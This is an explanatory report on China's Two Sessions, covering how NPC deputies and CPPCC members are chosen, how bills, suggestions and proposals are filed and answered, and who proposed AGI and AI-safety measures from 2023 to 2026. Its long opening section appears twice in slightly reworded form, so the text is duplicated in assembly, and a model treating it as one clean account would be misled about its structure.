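# Proposals on AGI and AI safety at China's Two Sessions, 2023 to 2026

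## The Two Sessions and the people who bring AI proposals to them

The Two Sessions (*lianghui*) are two political meetings that China holds every year. One is the full session of the country's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC). The other is for an advisory body that cannot make law, the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC). Both meetings open in Beijing at the start of March, within a day or so of each other, and last about a week. Together the two bodies have a little over 5,000 members, any of whom may send written requests to the state, such as for a new law, a research programme or a change to the school curriculum.

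Thousands of these requests arrive each March, most of them about matters like pensions, hospitals and farmland. AI has been a regular subject since 2023. Some proposers want a national programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a machine that can match people in most kinds of intellectual work. Others want the state to guard against the dangers of AI. Many more want computing power, training data, or help using existing AI in factories.

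The NPC has deputies and the CPPCC has members, though English-language coverage tends to call both "delegates". The distinction is useful because the two bodies choose their people differently and give them different powers.

### The National People's Congress

China's constitution makes the NPC the highest organ of state power. It can amend the constitution, fill the top state offices, pass the most important laws, approve the budget and ratify national development plans, according to NPC Observer's *FAQs*, a guide from a website that follows the legislature. But it meets for only a few days a year. The rest of the time, its Standing Committee of about 175 people acts as the working legislature and passes the vast majority of China's laws.

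The full congress has never voted down an item on its agenda, and NPC Observer accepts "rubber stamp" as a fair description of it. The description fits the Standing Committee less well. It has failed to pass one bill for lack of a majority and has quietly shelved four others, and drafts can change substantially before its final vote. Under Xi Jinping, though, the Communist Party has repeatedly told it to seek the leadership's instructions on major questions. A deputy who wants a law on AI therefore has to persuade the Standing Committee, the ministries and the Party, because very little is still undecided when the full congress votes in March.

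Ordinary voters elect NPC deputies only indirectly. Xinhua's *Q&A* (2025), an explainer by the state news agency, says that citizens directly elect only the congresses of townships and counties, and that each congress above that level is elected by the one below. A voter in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, votes for the congress of a city district. That congress elects the city's, the city's elects the province's, and the province's elects Anhui's deputies to the NPC. Provincial congresses vote by secret ballot, and candidates must outnumber seats by 20 to 50 percent. China Daily's *China's electoral system* adds that political parties and mass organisations may recommend candidates. In practice the Communist Party controls nominations at every level, so the candidates are people it has already accepted.

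The present congress, the 14th, has a five-year term that ends in March 2028. Its 35 electoral units, which include the provinces, Hong Kong, Macao and the armed forces, chose their deputies around the end of 2022 and start of 2023. All four sessions from 2023 to 2026 fall within this term, so they had largely the same deputies. Some deputies have served much longer. Liu Qingfeng, who chairs the Hefei speech-recognition company iFlytek, has represented Anhui, which now has 111 seats, in every term since 2003.

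The congress began with 2,977 deputies. According to Xinhua's *Deputies to 14th NPC broadly representative* (2023), 969 were Party and government officials, 634 (about 21 percent) were technical personnel, and 497 were workers and farmers.

### The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference

The CPPCC first met in September 1949, adopted a provisional constitution and served in place of a legislature until the NPC began work in 1954. Since then it has had only an advisory role. It has less power than Britain's House of Lords, which can amend and delay bills, although people sometimes compare the two, according to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

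The CPPCC National Committee's *Introduction to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* (2024) states that its Standing Committee chooses National Committee members after consultation within each profession or group. There is no public election. At least 60 percent of members must come from outside the Communist Party, but they must still uphold the Party's leadership. The organisation describes itself as part of the "united front", the Party's term for its alliance with people and groups outside it.

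The CPPCC's present National Committee, also the 14th, started with 2,172 members in March 2023 and runs until March 2028. The CPPCC divides its seats among 34 sectors, whereas the NPC divides its seats mainly by territory. China Daily lists ten sectors for political groups, eight for people's organisations such as the trade unions and the women's federation, and eleven for lines of work such as medicine, education, and science and technology. The rest are for ethnic minorities, religious bodies and invited figures from Hong Kong and Macao. A computer scientist can join through the science and technology sector or the China Association for Science and Technology. A company founder might join through the economics sector or the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, the official chamber for private business.

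### Why scientists and company heads hold seats

Part of the reason is that the government wants technical advice. China Daily's *CPPCC members contribute to scientific advancement, spokesman* (2022) reported that before the March 2022 session, the CPPCC's spokesman, Guo Weimin, said China still faced bottlenecks in core technologies. He said the body had organised its members, many of them prominent scientists, to look for solutions. The 14th committee has many members who can give such advice. Nanjing University's *Five NJU professors elected as CPPCC National Committee Members* names among the members Tian Tieniu, who works on computer vision, and Zhou Zhihua, one of China's best-known machine learning researchers.

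Political scientists give a less flattering account, in which a legislature without competitive elections can still help rulers learn what people want before discontent builds up. MacroPolo (2019), a think tank that studied China's economy and politics, called the NPC an "information feedback mechanism". It also borrowed the Princeton scholar Rory Truex's phrase "representation within bounds", meaning that deputies can pass on grievances and requests as long as these do not concern the Party's hold on power. MacroPolo's examples came from the 2019 session, when the leadership responded to businesses by cutting the social contributions that domestic companies had to pay and passing a new investment law to reassure foreign ones.

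AI seems to be a permitted topic at the Two Sessions. Company heads discuss it with reporters there, and state media publish their comments, including warnings about AI that people might be unable to control.

The CPPCC National Committee also expects members to explain the Party's policies to their own professions, and they promote official priorities in public. In March 2026 the physicist Pan Jianwei described national progress in quantum technology to the press at the Great Hall of the People, just before the CPPCC's opening meeting, and Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Advances in Quantum Technology, Sets Global Records with New Innovations* (2026) reported his account. This role makes it hard to infer members' private views from their proposals. Nancy Yu, in *Two Sessions on AI*, a survey of the 2024 meetings for the newsletter ChinaTalk, found that most proposers talked about AI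 as a way to raise industrial productivity, which was also the government's line that year. Some of them surely believed it. Still, a proposal that departs from the year's official theme is better evidence of its proposer's own views than one that follows it.

### The two documents that proposers hope to influence

A law is the hardest result for a proposer to get, but a few words in a government plan may have nearly as much effect. Two kinds of plan matter here.

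The Government Work Report is the speech the premier gives to the NPC on its opening day. It reviews the past year's results and sets targets and priorities for the year ahead. The State Council, China's cabinet, then divides the report's tasks among the ministries and names a lead ministry for each.

A Five-Year Plan covers a longer period. The Party's Central Committee outlines it the autumn before it starts, the government drafts the full text, and the NPC approves it in March of its first year. Ministries and provinces then write narrower plans to carry it out. Officials take instructions from both documents, though neither is written like a statute, with articles a court could apply. A technology that appears in them has a much better claim on public money.

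The four sessions met in rather different circumstances:

- In March 2023 the new deputies and members gathered about three months after the American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Chinese companies were hurrying to build chatbots of their own.
- In March 2024 Premier Li Qiang's work report introduced AI+, a programme to spread AI through industry and public services.
- The session of March 2025 came weeks after DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a reasoning model that approached the best American systems at a much lower reported cost.
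- In March 2026 the NPC adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities up to 2030.

### The main proposers and their stakes

Much of what follows comes from six people. Each has a stake in the subject, which the table lists beside their seat.

| Proposer | Seat | Post | Commercial or institutional stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu Songchun | CPPCC member | Director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | His institute exists to research AGI and would be a natural candidate for money from a national programme |
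| Liu Qingfeng | NPC deputy for Anhui | Founder and chairman of iFlytek | His company, partly state-owned, builds large language models and trains them on Chinese hardware |
| Zhou Hongyi | CPPCC member | Founder and chairman of 360 | His company sells internet security and would gain from security requirements for AI |
| Qi Xiangdong | CPPCC member | Chairman of Qi-Anxin | His company sells network security and would gain from subsidies for AI security products |
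| Zhang Yunquan | CPPCC member | Research fellow at the Institute of Computing Technology, Chinese Academy of Sciences | His field is high-performance computing, which any state effort to pool computing power would draw on |
| Miao Wei | CPPCC member | Former minister of industry and information technology | He once led the ministry that promotes and regulates the sector |

Yu identifies Zhou, Qi and Zhang as CPPCC members, and Shanghai Daily's *Policymakers make AI development proposals at Two Sessions*, also from 2024, confirms Zhou's membership. The same article shows that the pattern is common, listing Yang Jie, chairman of the state-owned carrier China Mobile, as a CPPCC member and Lei Jun, chief executive of the phone maker Xiaomi, as an NPC deputy. Lei asked that year for standards on smart driving while Xiaomi was moving into cars.

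Zhou had urged the government and state-owned enterprises to work with companies that have skills in both AI and security, a suggestion Yu called perhaps self-serving. I think there is more to consider than self-interest, though.

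## The Two Sessions and the people who bring AI proposals to them

The Two Sessions (*lianghui*) are the annual meetings of two Chinese state bodies, the National People's Congress (NPC) and the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC). They open in Beijing within a day or so of each other at the start of March and last about a week. The NPC is the national legislature, and the CPPCC is an advisory body that cannot make law. Together they have just over 5,000 members, each of whom may send the state written requests for things such as a new law, a research programme or a change to the school curriculum.

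Thousands of these requests arrive each March, most about matters like pensions, hospitals and farmland. AI has been a regular subject since 2023. Some proposers want a national programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Others want the state to guard against the dangers of AI. Many more want computing power, training data, or help using existing AI in factories.

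The NPC has deputies and the CPPCC has members, though English-language coverage tends to call them all "delegates". The distinction matters because deputies and members are chosen differently and have different powers.

### The National People's Congress

China's constitution makes the NPC the highest organ of state power. It can amend the constitution, fill the top state offices, pass the most important laws, approve the budget and ratify national development plans, according to NPC Observer's *FAQs*, a guide from a website that follows the legislature. But it meets for only a few days a year. For the rest of the year, its Standing Committee of about 175 people acts as the working legislature and passes the vast majority of China's laws.

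The full congress has never voted down an item on its agenda, and NPC Observer accepts "rubber stamp" as a fair description of it. The description fits the Standing Committee less well. It has failed to pass one bill for lack of a majority and has shelved four others indefinitely, and drafts can change a lot before its final vote. Under Xi Jinping, though, the Communist Party has repeatedly told the committee to seek the leadership's instructions on major questions. Very little is still undecided when the full congress votes in March, so a deputy who wants a law on AI has to persuade the Standing Committee, the ministries and the Party.

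Ordinary voters elect NPC deputies only indirectly. According to *Q&A* (2025), an explainer by the state news agency Xinhua, citizens directly elect only the congresses of townships and counties, and each congress above that level is elected by the one below. A voter in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, votes for the congress of a city district, which elects the city's congress, which elects the province's, which elects Anhui's deputies to the NPC. Deputies vote by secret ballot, and candidates should outnumber seats by 20 to 50 percent. China Daily's *China's electoral system* adds that political parties and mass organisations may recommend candidates. In practice the Communist Party controls nominations at every level, so the candidates are people it has already accepted.

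The present congress is the 14th. Its 35 electoral units, which include the provinces, Hong Kong, Macao and the armed forces, chose their deputies between December 2022 and January 2023, and its five-year term ends in March 2028. All four sessions from 2023 to 2026 therefore fall within one term, and largely the same people attended them. Some deputies have served much longer, including Liu Qingfeng, who chairs the Hefei speech-recognition company iFlytek and has held one of Anhui's seats (now 111) in every term since 2003.

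The congress began with 2,977 deputies. Xinhua's *Deputies to 14th NPC broadly representative* (2023) lists 969 officials, 634 technical personnel (about 21 percent of all deputies), and 497 workers and farmers among them.

### The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference

The CPPCC first met in September 1949, adopted a provisional constitution and stood in for a legislature until the NPC began work in 1954. Since then it has had only an advisory role. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, mentions that people sometimes compare the CPPCC to Britain's House of Lords. The comparison is loose because the Lords can also amend and delay bills.

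The Standing Committee of the CPPCC National Committee chooses the National Committee's members after consultation within each profession or group, according to the National Committee's *Introduction to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* (2024). There is no public election. At least 60 percent of the members of each new committee must come from outside the Communist Party, but they must still uphold the Party's leadership. The CPPCC describes itself as part of the "united front", the Party's term for its alliance with people and groups outside it.

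The present National Committee, also the 14th, started with 2,172 members in March 2023 and runs until March 2028. The CPPCC divides its seats into 34 sectors, whereas the NPC divides its seats mainly by territory. China Daily counts ten sectors for political groups, eight for people's organisations such as the trade unions and the women's federation, and eleven for lines of work such as medicine, education, and science and technology. The remaining five are for ethnic groups, religious bodies and invited figures from Hong Kong and Macao. A computer scientist can enter through the science and technology sector or the China Association for Science and Technology. A company founder might enter through the economics sector or the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, the official chamber for private business.

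### Why scientists and company heads hold seats

Part of the reason is that the government wants technical advice. China Daily's *CPPCC members contribute to scientific advancement, spokesman* (2022) reported that before the March 2022 session, the CPPCC's spokesman, Guo Weimin, said China still faced bottlenecks in core technologies and that the body had organised its members, many of them prominent scientists, to look for solutions. Nanjing University's *Five NJU professors elected as CPPCC National Committee Members* lists Tian Tieniu, who works on computer vision, and Zhou Zhihua, one of China's best-known machine learning researchers, among the 14th committee's members.

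Political scientists offer a less flattering account, in which rulers can use a legislature without competitive elections to learn what people want before discontent builds up. MacroPolo (2019), a think tank that studied China's economy and politics, called the NPC an "information feedback mechanism". It also borrowed the Princeton scholar Rory Truex's phrase "representation within bounds", which means that deputies can pass on grievances and requests as long as these do not concern the Party's hold on power. MacroPolo's examples came from the 2019 session, when the leadership cut the social contributions that domestic companies had to pay and passed a new investment law with foreign companies in mind.

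AI seems to be an acceptable topic for public discussion at the Two Sessions. Company heads talk about it with reporters there, and Chinese media publish their comments, including warnings about machines that people might be unable to control.

The CPPCC National Committee also expects members to explain the Party's policies to the public, and they represent official priorities there. In March 2026 the physicist Pan Jianwei met the press at the Great Hall of the People just before the CPPCC's opening meeting and described China's progress in quantum technology, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Advances in Quantum Technology, Sets Global Records with New Innovations* (2026). This double role makes proposals uncertain evidence of what members privately think. Nancy Yu, in *Two Sessions on AI*, a survey of the 2024 meetings for the newsletter ChinaTalk, found that most proposers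 talked about AI as a way to raise industrial productivity, which was also the government's line that year. Some of them surely believed it, but an outsider can learn more about a proposer from a proposal that departs from the year's official theme than from one that follows it.

### The two documents that proposers hope to influence

A law is the hardest outcome for a proposer to achieve, but a few words in a government plan may have nearly as much effect.

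The Government Work Report is the premier's address to the NPC on its opening day. It reviews the past year's results and sets targets and priorities for the year ahead. The State Council, China's cabinet, then divides the report's tasks among the ministries and names a lead ministry for each.

A Five-Year Plan covers a longer period. The Party's Central Committee sets the broad direction the autumn before the plan begins, the government drafts the full text, and the NPC approves it in March of the plan's first year. Ministries and provinces then write narrower plans to carry it out. Officials take their instructions from both documents, although neither is written like a statute, with articles that a court could apply. A technology that appears in them has a much stronger claim on public money.

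The four sessions met in rather different circumstances:

- In March 2023 the new deputies and members gathered about three months after the American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Chinese companies were hurrying to build chatbots of their own.
- In March 2024 Premier Li Qiang's work report introduced AI+, a programme to spread AI through industry and public services.
- The session of March 2025 came weeks after DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a reasoning model that approached the best American systems at a much lower reported cost.
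- In March 2026 the NPC adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities up to 2030.

### The main proposers and their stakes

Six people account for much of the debate, and all of them have a stake in it. The table lists each person's interest beside their seat.

| Proposer | Seat | Post | Commercial or institutional stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu Songchun | CPPCC member | Director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | His institute exists to research AGI and would be a natural candidate for money from a national programme |
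| Liu Qingfeng | NPC deputy for Anhui | Founder and chairman of iFlytek | His company, partly state-owned, builds large language models on Chinese hardware |
| Zhou Hongyi | CPPCC member | Founder and chairman of 360 | His company sells internet security and would gain from security requirements for AI |
| Qi Xiangdong | CPPCC member | Chairman of Qi-Anxin | His company sells network security and would gain from subsidies for AI security products |
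| Zhang Yunquan | CPPCC member | Research fellow at the Institute of Computing Technology, Chinese Academy of Sciences | His field is high-performance computing, which any state effort to pool computing power would draw on |
| Miao Wei | CPPCC member | Former minister of industry and information technology | He once led the ministry that promotes and regulates the sector |

Yu identifies Zhou, Qi and Zhang as CPPCC members, and Shanghai Daily's *Policymakers make AI development proposals at Two Sessions*, also from 2024, confirms Zhou's membership. The same article gives other examples of such overlaps, listing Yang Jie, chairman of the carrier China Mobile, as a CPPCC member and Lei Jun, chief executive of the phone maker Xiaomi, as an NPC deputy. Lei asked that year for standards on smart driving while his company was moving into cars.

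Zhou had urged the government and state-owned enterprises to work with companies that have skills in both AI and security, which Yu thought was perhaps self-serving. But someone who has spent a career selling protection against hackers may well believe that AI is dangerous, and may have better grounds than most to think so. Either his interest or his belief could have led him to make the proposal, so an outsider cannot tell from the proposal alone which did. The same is true of a scientist who asks for more research money in his own field. Miao, who has left office, probably has the least to gain.

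### Two terms that are hard to translate

The proposers write in Chinese, and two of the terms they rely on have no single English equivalent.

*Tongyong rengong zhineng* is the standard Chinese for AGI. *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose", so the phrase can also describe present-day models that handle many tasks. This ambiguity makes Zhou's 2024 remarks hard to translate. In Yu's English, Zhou sorts the risks of "general artificial intelligence" into three groups, and the Chinese behind that phrase is almost certainly *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The first two groups, weaknesses in the networks, data and output of large models and people misusing those models, concern systems that already exist. Only the third, whether humans could keep control of a much stronger AI, concerns AGI in the usual English sense. Translating the phrase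 as "AGI" throughout makes all three sound like worries about a future machine, while "general-purpose AI" makes the third look out of place.

*Anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers in the field mostly use "safety" for harm from a system's own failures or behaviour, and "security" for protection against attackers or threats to the state. In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee issued a document with *anquan* in its title, which AI Safety in China translates as *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. The risks in it include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, infringement of personal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive areas such as psychological counselling. An English-speaking engineer would call the unreliable answers a safety problem, but might not know what to call the violations of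 "core socialist values". Anyone who counts "AI safety proposals" at the Two Sessions has to decide which *anquan* proposals to include, and the total depends heavily on those decisions.

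## How a proposal is filed, assigned and answered

In English reports on the Two Sessions, "proposal" can mean three things. In a bill (*yi'an*), a group of NPC deputies asks the legislature to act, nearly always by making or amending a law. In a suggestion (*jianyi*), one or more deputies ask a ministry or some other body to do something. A CPPCC proposal (*ti'an*) is a request similar to a suggestion, but from CPPCC members or groups.

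A person's seat determines which of these he can file. Liu Qingfeng, as a deputy, can file suggestions on his own and sign a bill. Zhu Songchun, Zhou Hongyi and Qi Xiangdong can file only CPPCC proposals, so any report that one of them submitted a "bill" is wrong.

### Bills

Under the rules of procedure of the National People's Congress (2021), a bill from deputies needs the backing of a whole delegation, such as Anhui's, or of at least 30 deputies. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Deputies* (2025) also requires the bill to state its purpose, its grounds and what it proposes. These bills need not include a draft law, and only about half do (51.8 percent in 2021), according to NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024). Government bodies can also submit bills, but theirs must include a full text.

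During the session, a temporary office called the Secretariat screens the deputies' bills and advises the Presidium, which runs the session, on whether to put any of them to the full congress. In the 45 years before 2024 it recommended only one deputies' bill for immediate consideration, a 1993 request from Guangdong's delegation for a committee to prepare for the handover of Hong Kong. The organisers fix the agenda in advance, and NPC Observer quotes a former official's worry that new bills would bring in "uncertain and uncontrollable factors". The congress would also find it hard to vote on a bill that has no text.

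The Presidium sends each bill to one of the NPC's ten special committees, permanent bodies that each cover a group of subjects. Over the next four to six months, the committee asks the relevant ministries and Party bodies for their opinions and talks to the bill's sponsors. In October or December it sends the NPC Standing Committee a report containing a short summary of each bill, the ministries' views and its own recommendation.

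The recommendation depends mostly on how far work on the law has already progressed. The Standing Committee keeps a five-year legislative plan, which sorts future laws by how ready they are, and a yearly plan of drafts it expects to review. If a law is already in a plan, the special committee usually asks its drafters to study the bill and speed up their work. If it is not, the special committee may recommend adding it "when the conditions are ripe" or reply that existing rules are enough.

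Ministries rarely reject a proposal outright, so readers have to interpret their wording. In 2024, deputies asked for a Chips Law to cover the semiconductor industry's supply chains, equipment and research. Changhao (2025) reports in *February 2025*, an issue of NPC Observer's newsletter, that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, wanted more study of whether such a law was necessary or feasible. The special committee agreed, which meant the law would not go ahead for the time being. Three bills that year for a law to promote the digital economy got a much more definite answer, because the committee had already set up a drafting team with 18 other agencies and started work in May. Bills for an AI law have gone through the same procedure.

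Deputies submitted an average of 465 bills a year from 2013 to 2022. Deputies to the present congress have submitted far fewer: 271 in 2023, 298 in 2024 (294 for legislation) and 269 in 2025 (268 for legislation). The 226 bills submitted in March 2026 were the fewest in at least two decades, according to Changhao (2026).

Changhao (2025), in *May 2025*, tentatively attributes the decline to checks that the Standing Committee has introduced since 2020. Government agencies now brief deputies before the session on their current work and recommend topics for future proposals. The delegations also vet drafts, and probably stop some that are politically unsuitable or of little interest to the agency concerned. The same checks formally apply to suggestions, yet the number of suggestions has trended upward for several terms. Changhao guesses that deputies filing suggestions are harder to monitor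 because they need no co-sponsors.

The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会工作报告* (2026), the draft of its annual work report, sorts the 269 bills of 2025 by outcome. Nineteen concerned laws the Standing Committee had since passed, or made requests that those laws covered. Another 30 concerned draft laws already before it, and 121, including five for an AI law, concerned projects in its legislative plans. Of the remaining 99, one asked for an inspection rather than a law.

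The success rate is probably below 7 percent (19 of 269), because one of the nineteen bills could not have prompted the law it asked for. That bill called for a law to promote the private economy, but the Standing Committee had already reviewed a draft in late February 2025, before the deputies met. It passed the law on 30 April.

Some bills have had a clearer effect. One in 2021 led the NPC's agriculture committee to draft and submit a law protecting China's black soil that same year. In 2007 the Standing Committee amended the Civil Procedure Law mainly on the basis of a deputies' bill, though NPC Observer knows of no other such case. Xing Binwen, a law professor who studied the committee reports on 10,072 bills from 1983 to 2015, found that their influence was indirect. Repeated bills can help get a law into a legislative plan, keep its drafters working, and force ministries to disclose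 their progress each year. This can take decades. After years of bills for a household registration law, a special committee conceded in 2002 that the 1950s rules no longer met practical needs, but the law entered a five-year legislative plan as a formal project only in 2023.

### Suggestions

A suggestion needs only one signature and can concern any part of the state's work. Deputies may file one at any time of year, but nearly all are filed at the March session. In 2025 they filed 9,160 during the session and 150 outside it.

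The National People's Congress law on deputies requires the Standing Committee's offices to pass each suggestion to the responsible body. That body must study it, consult the deputy and reply within three months of the referral, or six if the suggestion covers many matters or is hard to deal with. The law does not list what the reply must contain or oblige the body to agree. The Standing Committee later receives a report on how the bodies handled the suggestions, and the law requires this report to be published.

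At a meeting on 26 March 2025, officials distributed that year's 9,160 suggestions to 211 bodies, according to Xinhua's *Suggestions made by Chinese lawmakers move toward implementation* (2025). Ordinary replies were therefore due by about late June, and replies to harder suggestions by late September. By November the bodies had answered all the suggestions on schedule, China Daily's *Lawmakers' thousands of proposals receive responses* (2025) reported.

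A few suggestions get closer attention. Each year the Council of Chairpersons, which leads the NPC Standing Committee, picks priority topics and assigns special committees to supervise the replies. The Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2025年度代表工作计划* (2025), its plan for work with deputies, also gives the committee's Party group a part in choosing these topics. The 23 topics for 2025 covered 231 suggestions. Ten of these were on the use of AI in manufacturing, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the replies to them. None of the other 22 topics mentioned AI.

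The NPC Standing Committee also gives a breakdown of the replies by grade:

| Grade | Meaning | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The problem is already solved, or the body has adopted all or part of the suggestion | 4,814 | 59.5% |
| A2 | The body can largely solve the problem within the year | 203 | 2.5% |
| A3 | Existing rules already cover the problem | 866 | 10.7% |
| B1 | The problem is in a near-term work plan, and the body can largely solve it within three years | 163 | 2.0% |
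| B2 | The problem is in a broader work programme | 57 | 0.7% |
| C1 | The body cannot easily solve the problem for now, but will use the suggestion for reference | 1,870 | 23.1% |
| C2 | Law, policy or present conditions rule out a solution | 120 | 1.5% |

There were 8,093 replies in total, fewer than the number of suggestions, presumably because one reply can answer several. Grades A and B together make up 75.4 percent of the replies, which the Standing Committee presents as the share where the problem has been solved or will be solved in stages.

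That percentage includes more than the cases where deputies got what they asked for. A1 covers ideas the body accepted, in full or in part, as well as problems that were already solved. An A3 reply can mean that the deputy asked for something the rules already provided, and A3 replies account for more than a tenth of the total. Only 1.5 percent of replies were outright refusals, but the 23.1 percent in C1 were also refusals for the time being.

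Individual deputies can still find the process useful. Xie (2026), in *全国人大代表建议办理,“金点子”何以“落地有声”?*, a news report on how agencies handle suggestions, interviewed Wu Meifang, who had filed 34 suggestions or bills in just over eight years. She said that all had received answers and some had led to action. After she wrote to the national prosecutors' office about youth crime in 2025, its staff contacted her several times within three months. According to the article, the number of minors referred for prosecution fell by 9.8 percent that year. One suggestion filed in March is unlikely to explain much of that national fall, though the prosecutors may well have taken her seriously.

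### CPPCC proposals

The CPPCC has national rules on proposals, and its provincial committees write their own versions. The CPPCC Guizhou Provincial Committee's version, *中国人民政治协商会议贵州省委员会提案工作条例* (2024), allows proposals from individual members, the political parties and people's organisations in the CPPCC, its special committees, its sectors, and the small groups that members form during the yearly session. A proposal needs no minimum number of signatures, whereas a bill needs 30. A committee on proposals screens submissions and sends those it accepts to the responsible bodies, which must reply in writing.

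Screening affects proposals more than suggestions. People's Daily (2026) reported that the CPPCC National Committee had received 5,865 proposals by the evening of 5 March 2026. It filed 5,005 of them, merged 451 with others, and downgraded 409 to "opinions and suggestions", a less formal category. Individual members wrote about 90 percent of the filed proposals, and organisations or groups wrote the rest. The economy was the largest subject, at 42 percent.

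The proportions had been similar the year before. According to CGTN (2025), the state's international broadcaster, the CPPCC received 6,019 proposals between the 2024 session and March 2025 and filed 5,091, of which the responsible bodies had handled 99.9 percent. "Handled" includes proposals they turned down. CGTN adds that every proposal must get a reply, adopted or not, though Guizhou's rules guarantee a written reply only for proposals that pass screening.

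The deadlines in the deputies law do not cover CPPCC proposals, but agencies tend to handle them in the same yearly round as suggestions. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *上海市人民政府办理市人大代表建议和市政协提案办法* (2026), for example, sets the city-level rules for both. Under these rules, the city government's General Office assesses how well each bureau handles them.

China Daily's *议案与提案 motion&proposal* (2010) explains that a bill becomes binding if the NPC passes it, but a CPPCC proposal never does, even if the CPPCC accepts it. This may matter little to a member who wants a research programme or new technical standards, since a ministry can often provide those without a new law. Senior CPPCC figures can also press for an answer. China Daily's *AI proposal spotlighted in Zheng Jianbang’s visit to MOST* (2020) reports that Zheng Jianbang, then a vice-chairman of the National Committee, visited the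 Ministry of Science and Technology to check how it was handling proposals, including one on AI.

The CPPCC steers its members the way the NPC steers its deputies. It publishes lists of suggested topics, holds briefings, and tells members that it values the quality of proposals over their quantity.

### What a reply looks like

Some ministries and local governments publish their replies. In one from Shantou, a manufacturing city in Guangdong, the agency agrees with a proposal on AI without making clear what it has changed. The Shantou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *关于市政协十四届五次会议第20260029号提案的答复* (1 July 2026) answers a proposal from the city's Federation of Industry and Commerce, the official business chamber, that the city plan quickly for AI and smart manufacturing. The bureau marked its letter "class A" but did not define the class. If the city's scale resembles the national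 one, class A means that the problem is solved, the bureau has adopted the proposal, or existing rules cover it.

The letter opens with thanks, then lists the chamber's main requests: maps of local industry and of companies the city might attract, a core industrial district, product testing sites, and lessons from Hefei, which is known for investing public money in companies to bring them there. The bureau calls the requests well targeted and forward-looking.

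The first part of the answer mostly lists what is already in place. The city has named AI and smart manufacturing as an area of growth for 2026 to 2030 and put them in its industrial catalogue. It counts 49 larger AI-related companies with an output of 10.36 billion yuan, and 114 larger makers of smart manufacturing equipment. A telecoms company has built a computing centre and plans to more than double its capacity, while a data centre has started its second phase. The provincial government has opened applications for AI projects in industry. The bureau turns to its own next steps only at the end, where it promises to speed up work on a planned "science city" and to attract projects that are ready for production.

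The second part comes closest to what the chamber wanted. The bureau says it will speed up the two maps, build the core district in the science city, and open sites in industrial parks where companies can test cleaning, delivery and security products. It gives no dates or budget for these plans. "Speed up" may mean that work on the maps had already begun.

On Hefei's example, the bureau has started to study an investment fund that would mix state and private money. The study might have begun before the proposal or because of it. The bureau also cites a self-driving project it attracted in 2025 with capital from a state-owned company, and promises a more professional team to find investments.

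The last part deals with AI in the city's older industries and again begins with results. An AI platform already serves local toymakers, and the bureau says it has cut the time they need to add AI to a product by 60 percent. Toy companies signed contracts for about 120,000 AI modules in 2025. A digital centre for textile companies is also running. The bureau aims to raise the use of AI above 60 percent, though it does not say of what, and to develop three to five leading AI toy companies. It gives no date for either target.

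Most of the specific facts in the letter describe work that had started before the bureau replied, and the 2025 contracts and investment came before the annual session to which the chamber sent its proposal. The new commitments are vaguer. A "class A" mark could be accurate, since the city intends to do most of what the chamber asked for, and probably would have done much of it anyway.

It is also hard to tell from national replies whether a proposal changed policy, because an outsider would need to know what the ministry planned before the proposal arrived. The briefings before the session make this harder. If a ministry recommends a topic, a deputy writes a suggestion on it and the ministry then agrees, the reply counts toward the official adoption rate even though the idea came from the ministry. The rate can also miss influence, because an official who files a suggestion under C1 "for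 reference" may use the idea two years later without mentioning its source.

### What outsiders can see

Bills have the fullest public record. Each spring, the Standing Committee publishes a list with every bill's title, lead sponsor and number of sponsors. The special committees' reports summarise the bills' contents at the end of the year, usually in a few sentences. The full texts stay private, which made it hard for Xing to measure how much bills shape the wording of laws.

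The committee reports allow some checks. For example, the NPC Supervisory and Judicial Affairs Committee's *全国人民代表大会监察和司法委员会关于第十四届全国人民代表大会第一次会议主席团交付审议的代表提出的议案审议结果的报告* (2023) shows that 32 of the committee's 37 bills asked for laws already in a legislative plan, and that 17 of those 32 concerned a single law on public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors. No comparable account exists for each of the thousands of suggestions. The Standing Committee's report breaks them down by broad subject and by grade of reply. AI has no subject heading of its own, so suggestions about it could fall under science and education, industry, or economic planning, among others.

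CPPCC proposals are sometimes published in full, often because they were chosen as good examples. Chen and Zhao (2021), in *以协商实现治理*, studied the proposals that Shanghai's CPPCC selected for its website from 2012 to 2020. They found that quality varied considerably between subjects, and that the members who filed proposals were not evenly spread across the CPPCC. Such a selection can show what the organisation values, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often ordinary proposals succeed.

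Most of what outsiders know about the AI proposals comes from company press releases and interviews around the March meetings. These are good evidence of what proposers wanted the public to hear but weaker evidence of what they filed, because an interview may leave out the dull parts of a proposal or add ideas that were never in it. A company may also announce a CPPCC proposal that screeners later merge with another or downgrade, as they did with about 15 percent of the proposals received by 5 March 2026.

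News coverage favours proposals from people with press offices. The head of a listed technology company can expect coverage, while an academic who files a suggestion on AI safety may get none. A count of AI proposals based on news reports will therefore miss an unknown number, and the missing ones are unlikely to be a random sample.

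## Zhu Songchun's proposal for a national AGI programme

In March 2023, Zhu Songchun submitted a proposal to the CPPCC asking China to give AGI the priority it had once given to nuclear weapons. Zhu, who became known for his work in computer vision, directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* translates into English a Chinese news report that summarizes and quotes the proposal but is not the filed text.

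### What Zhu asked for

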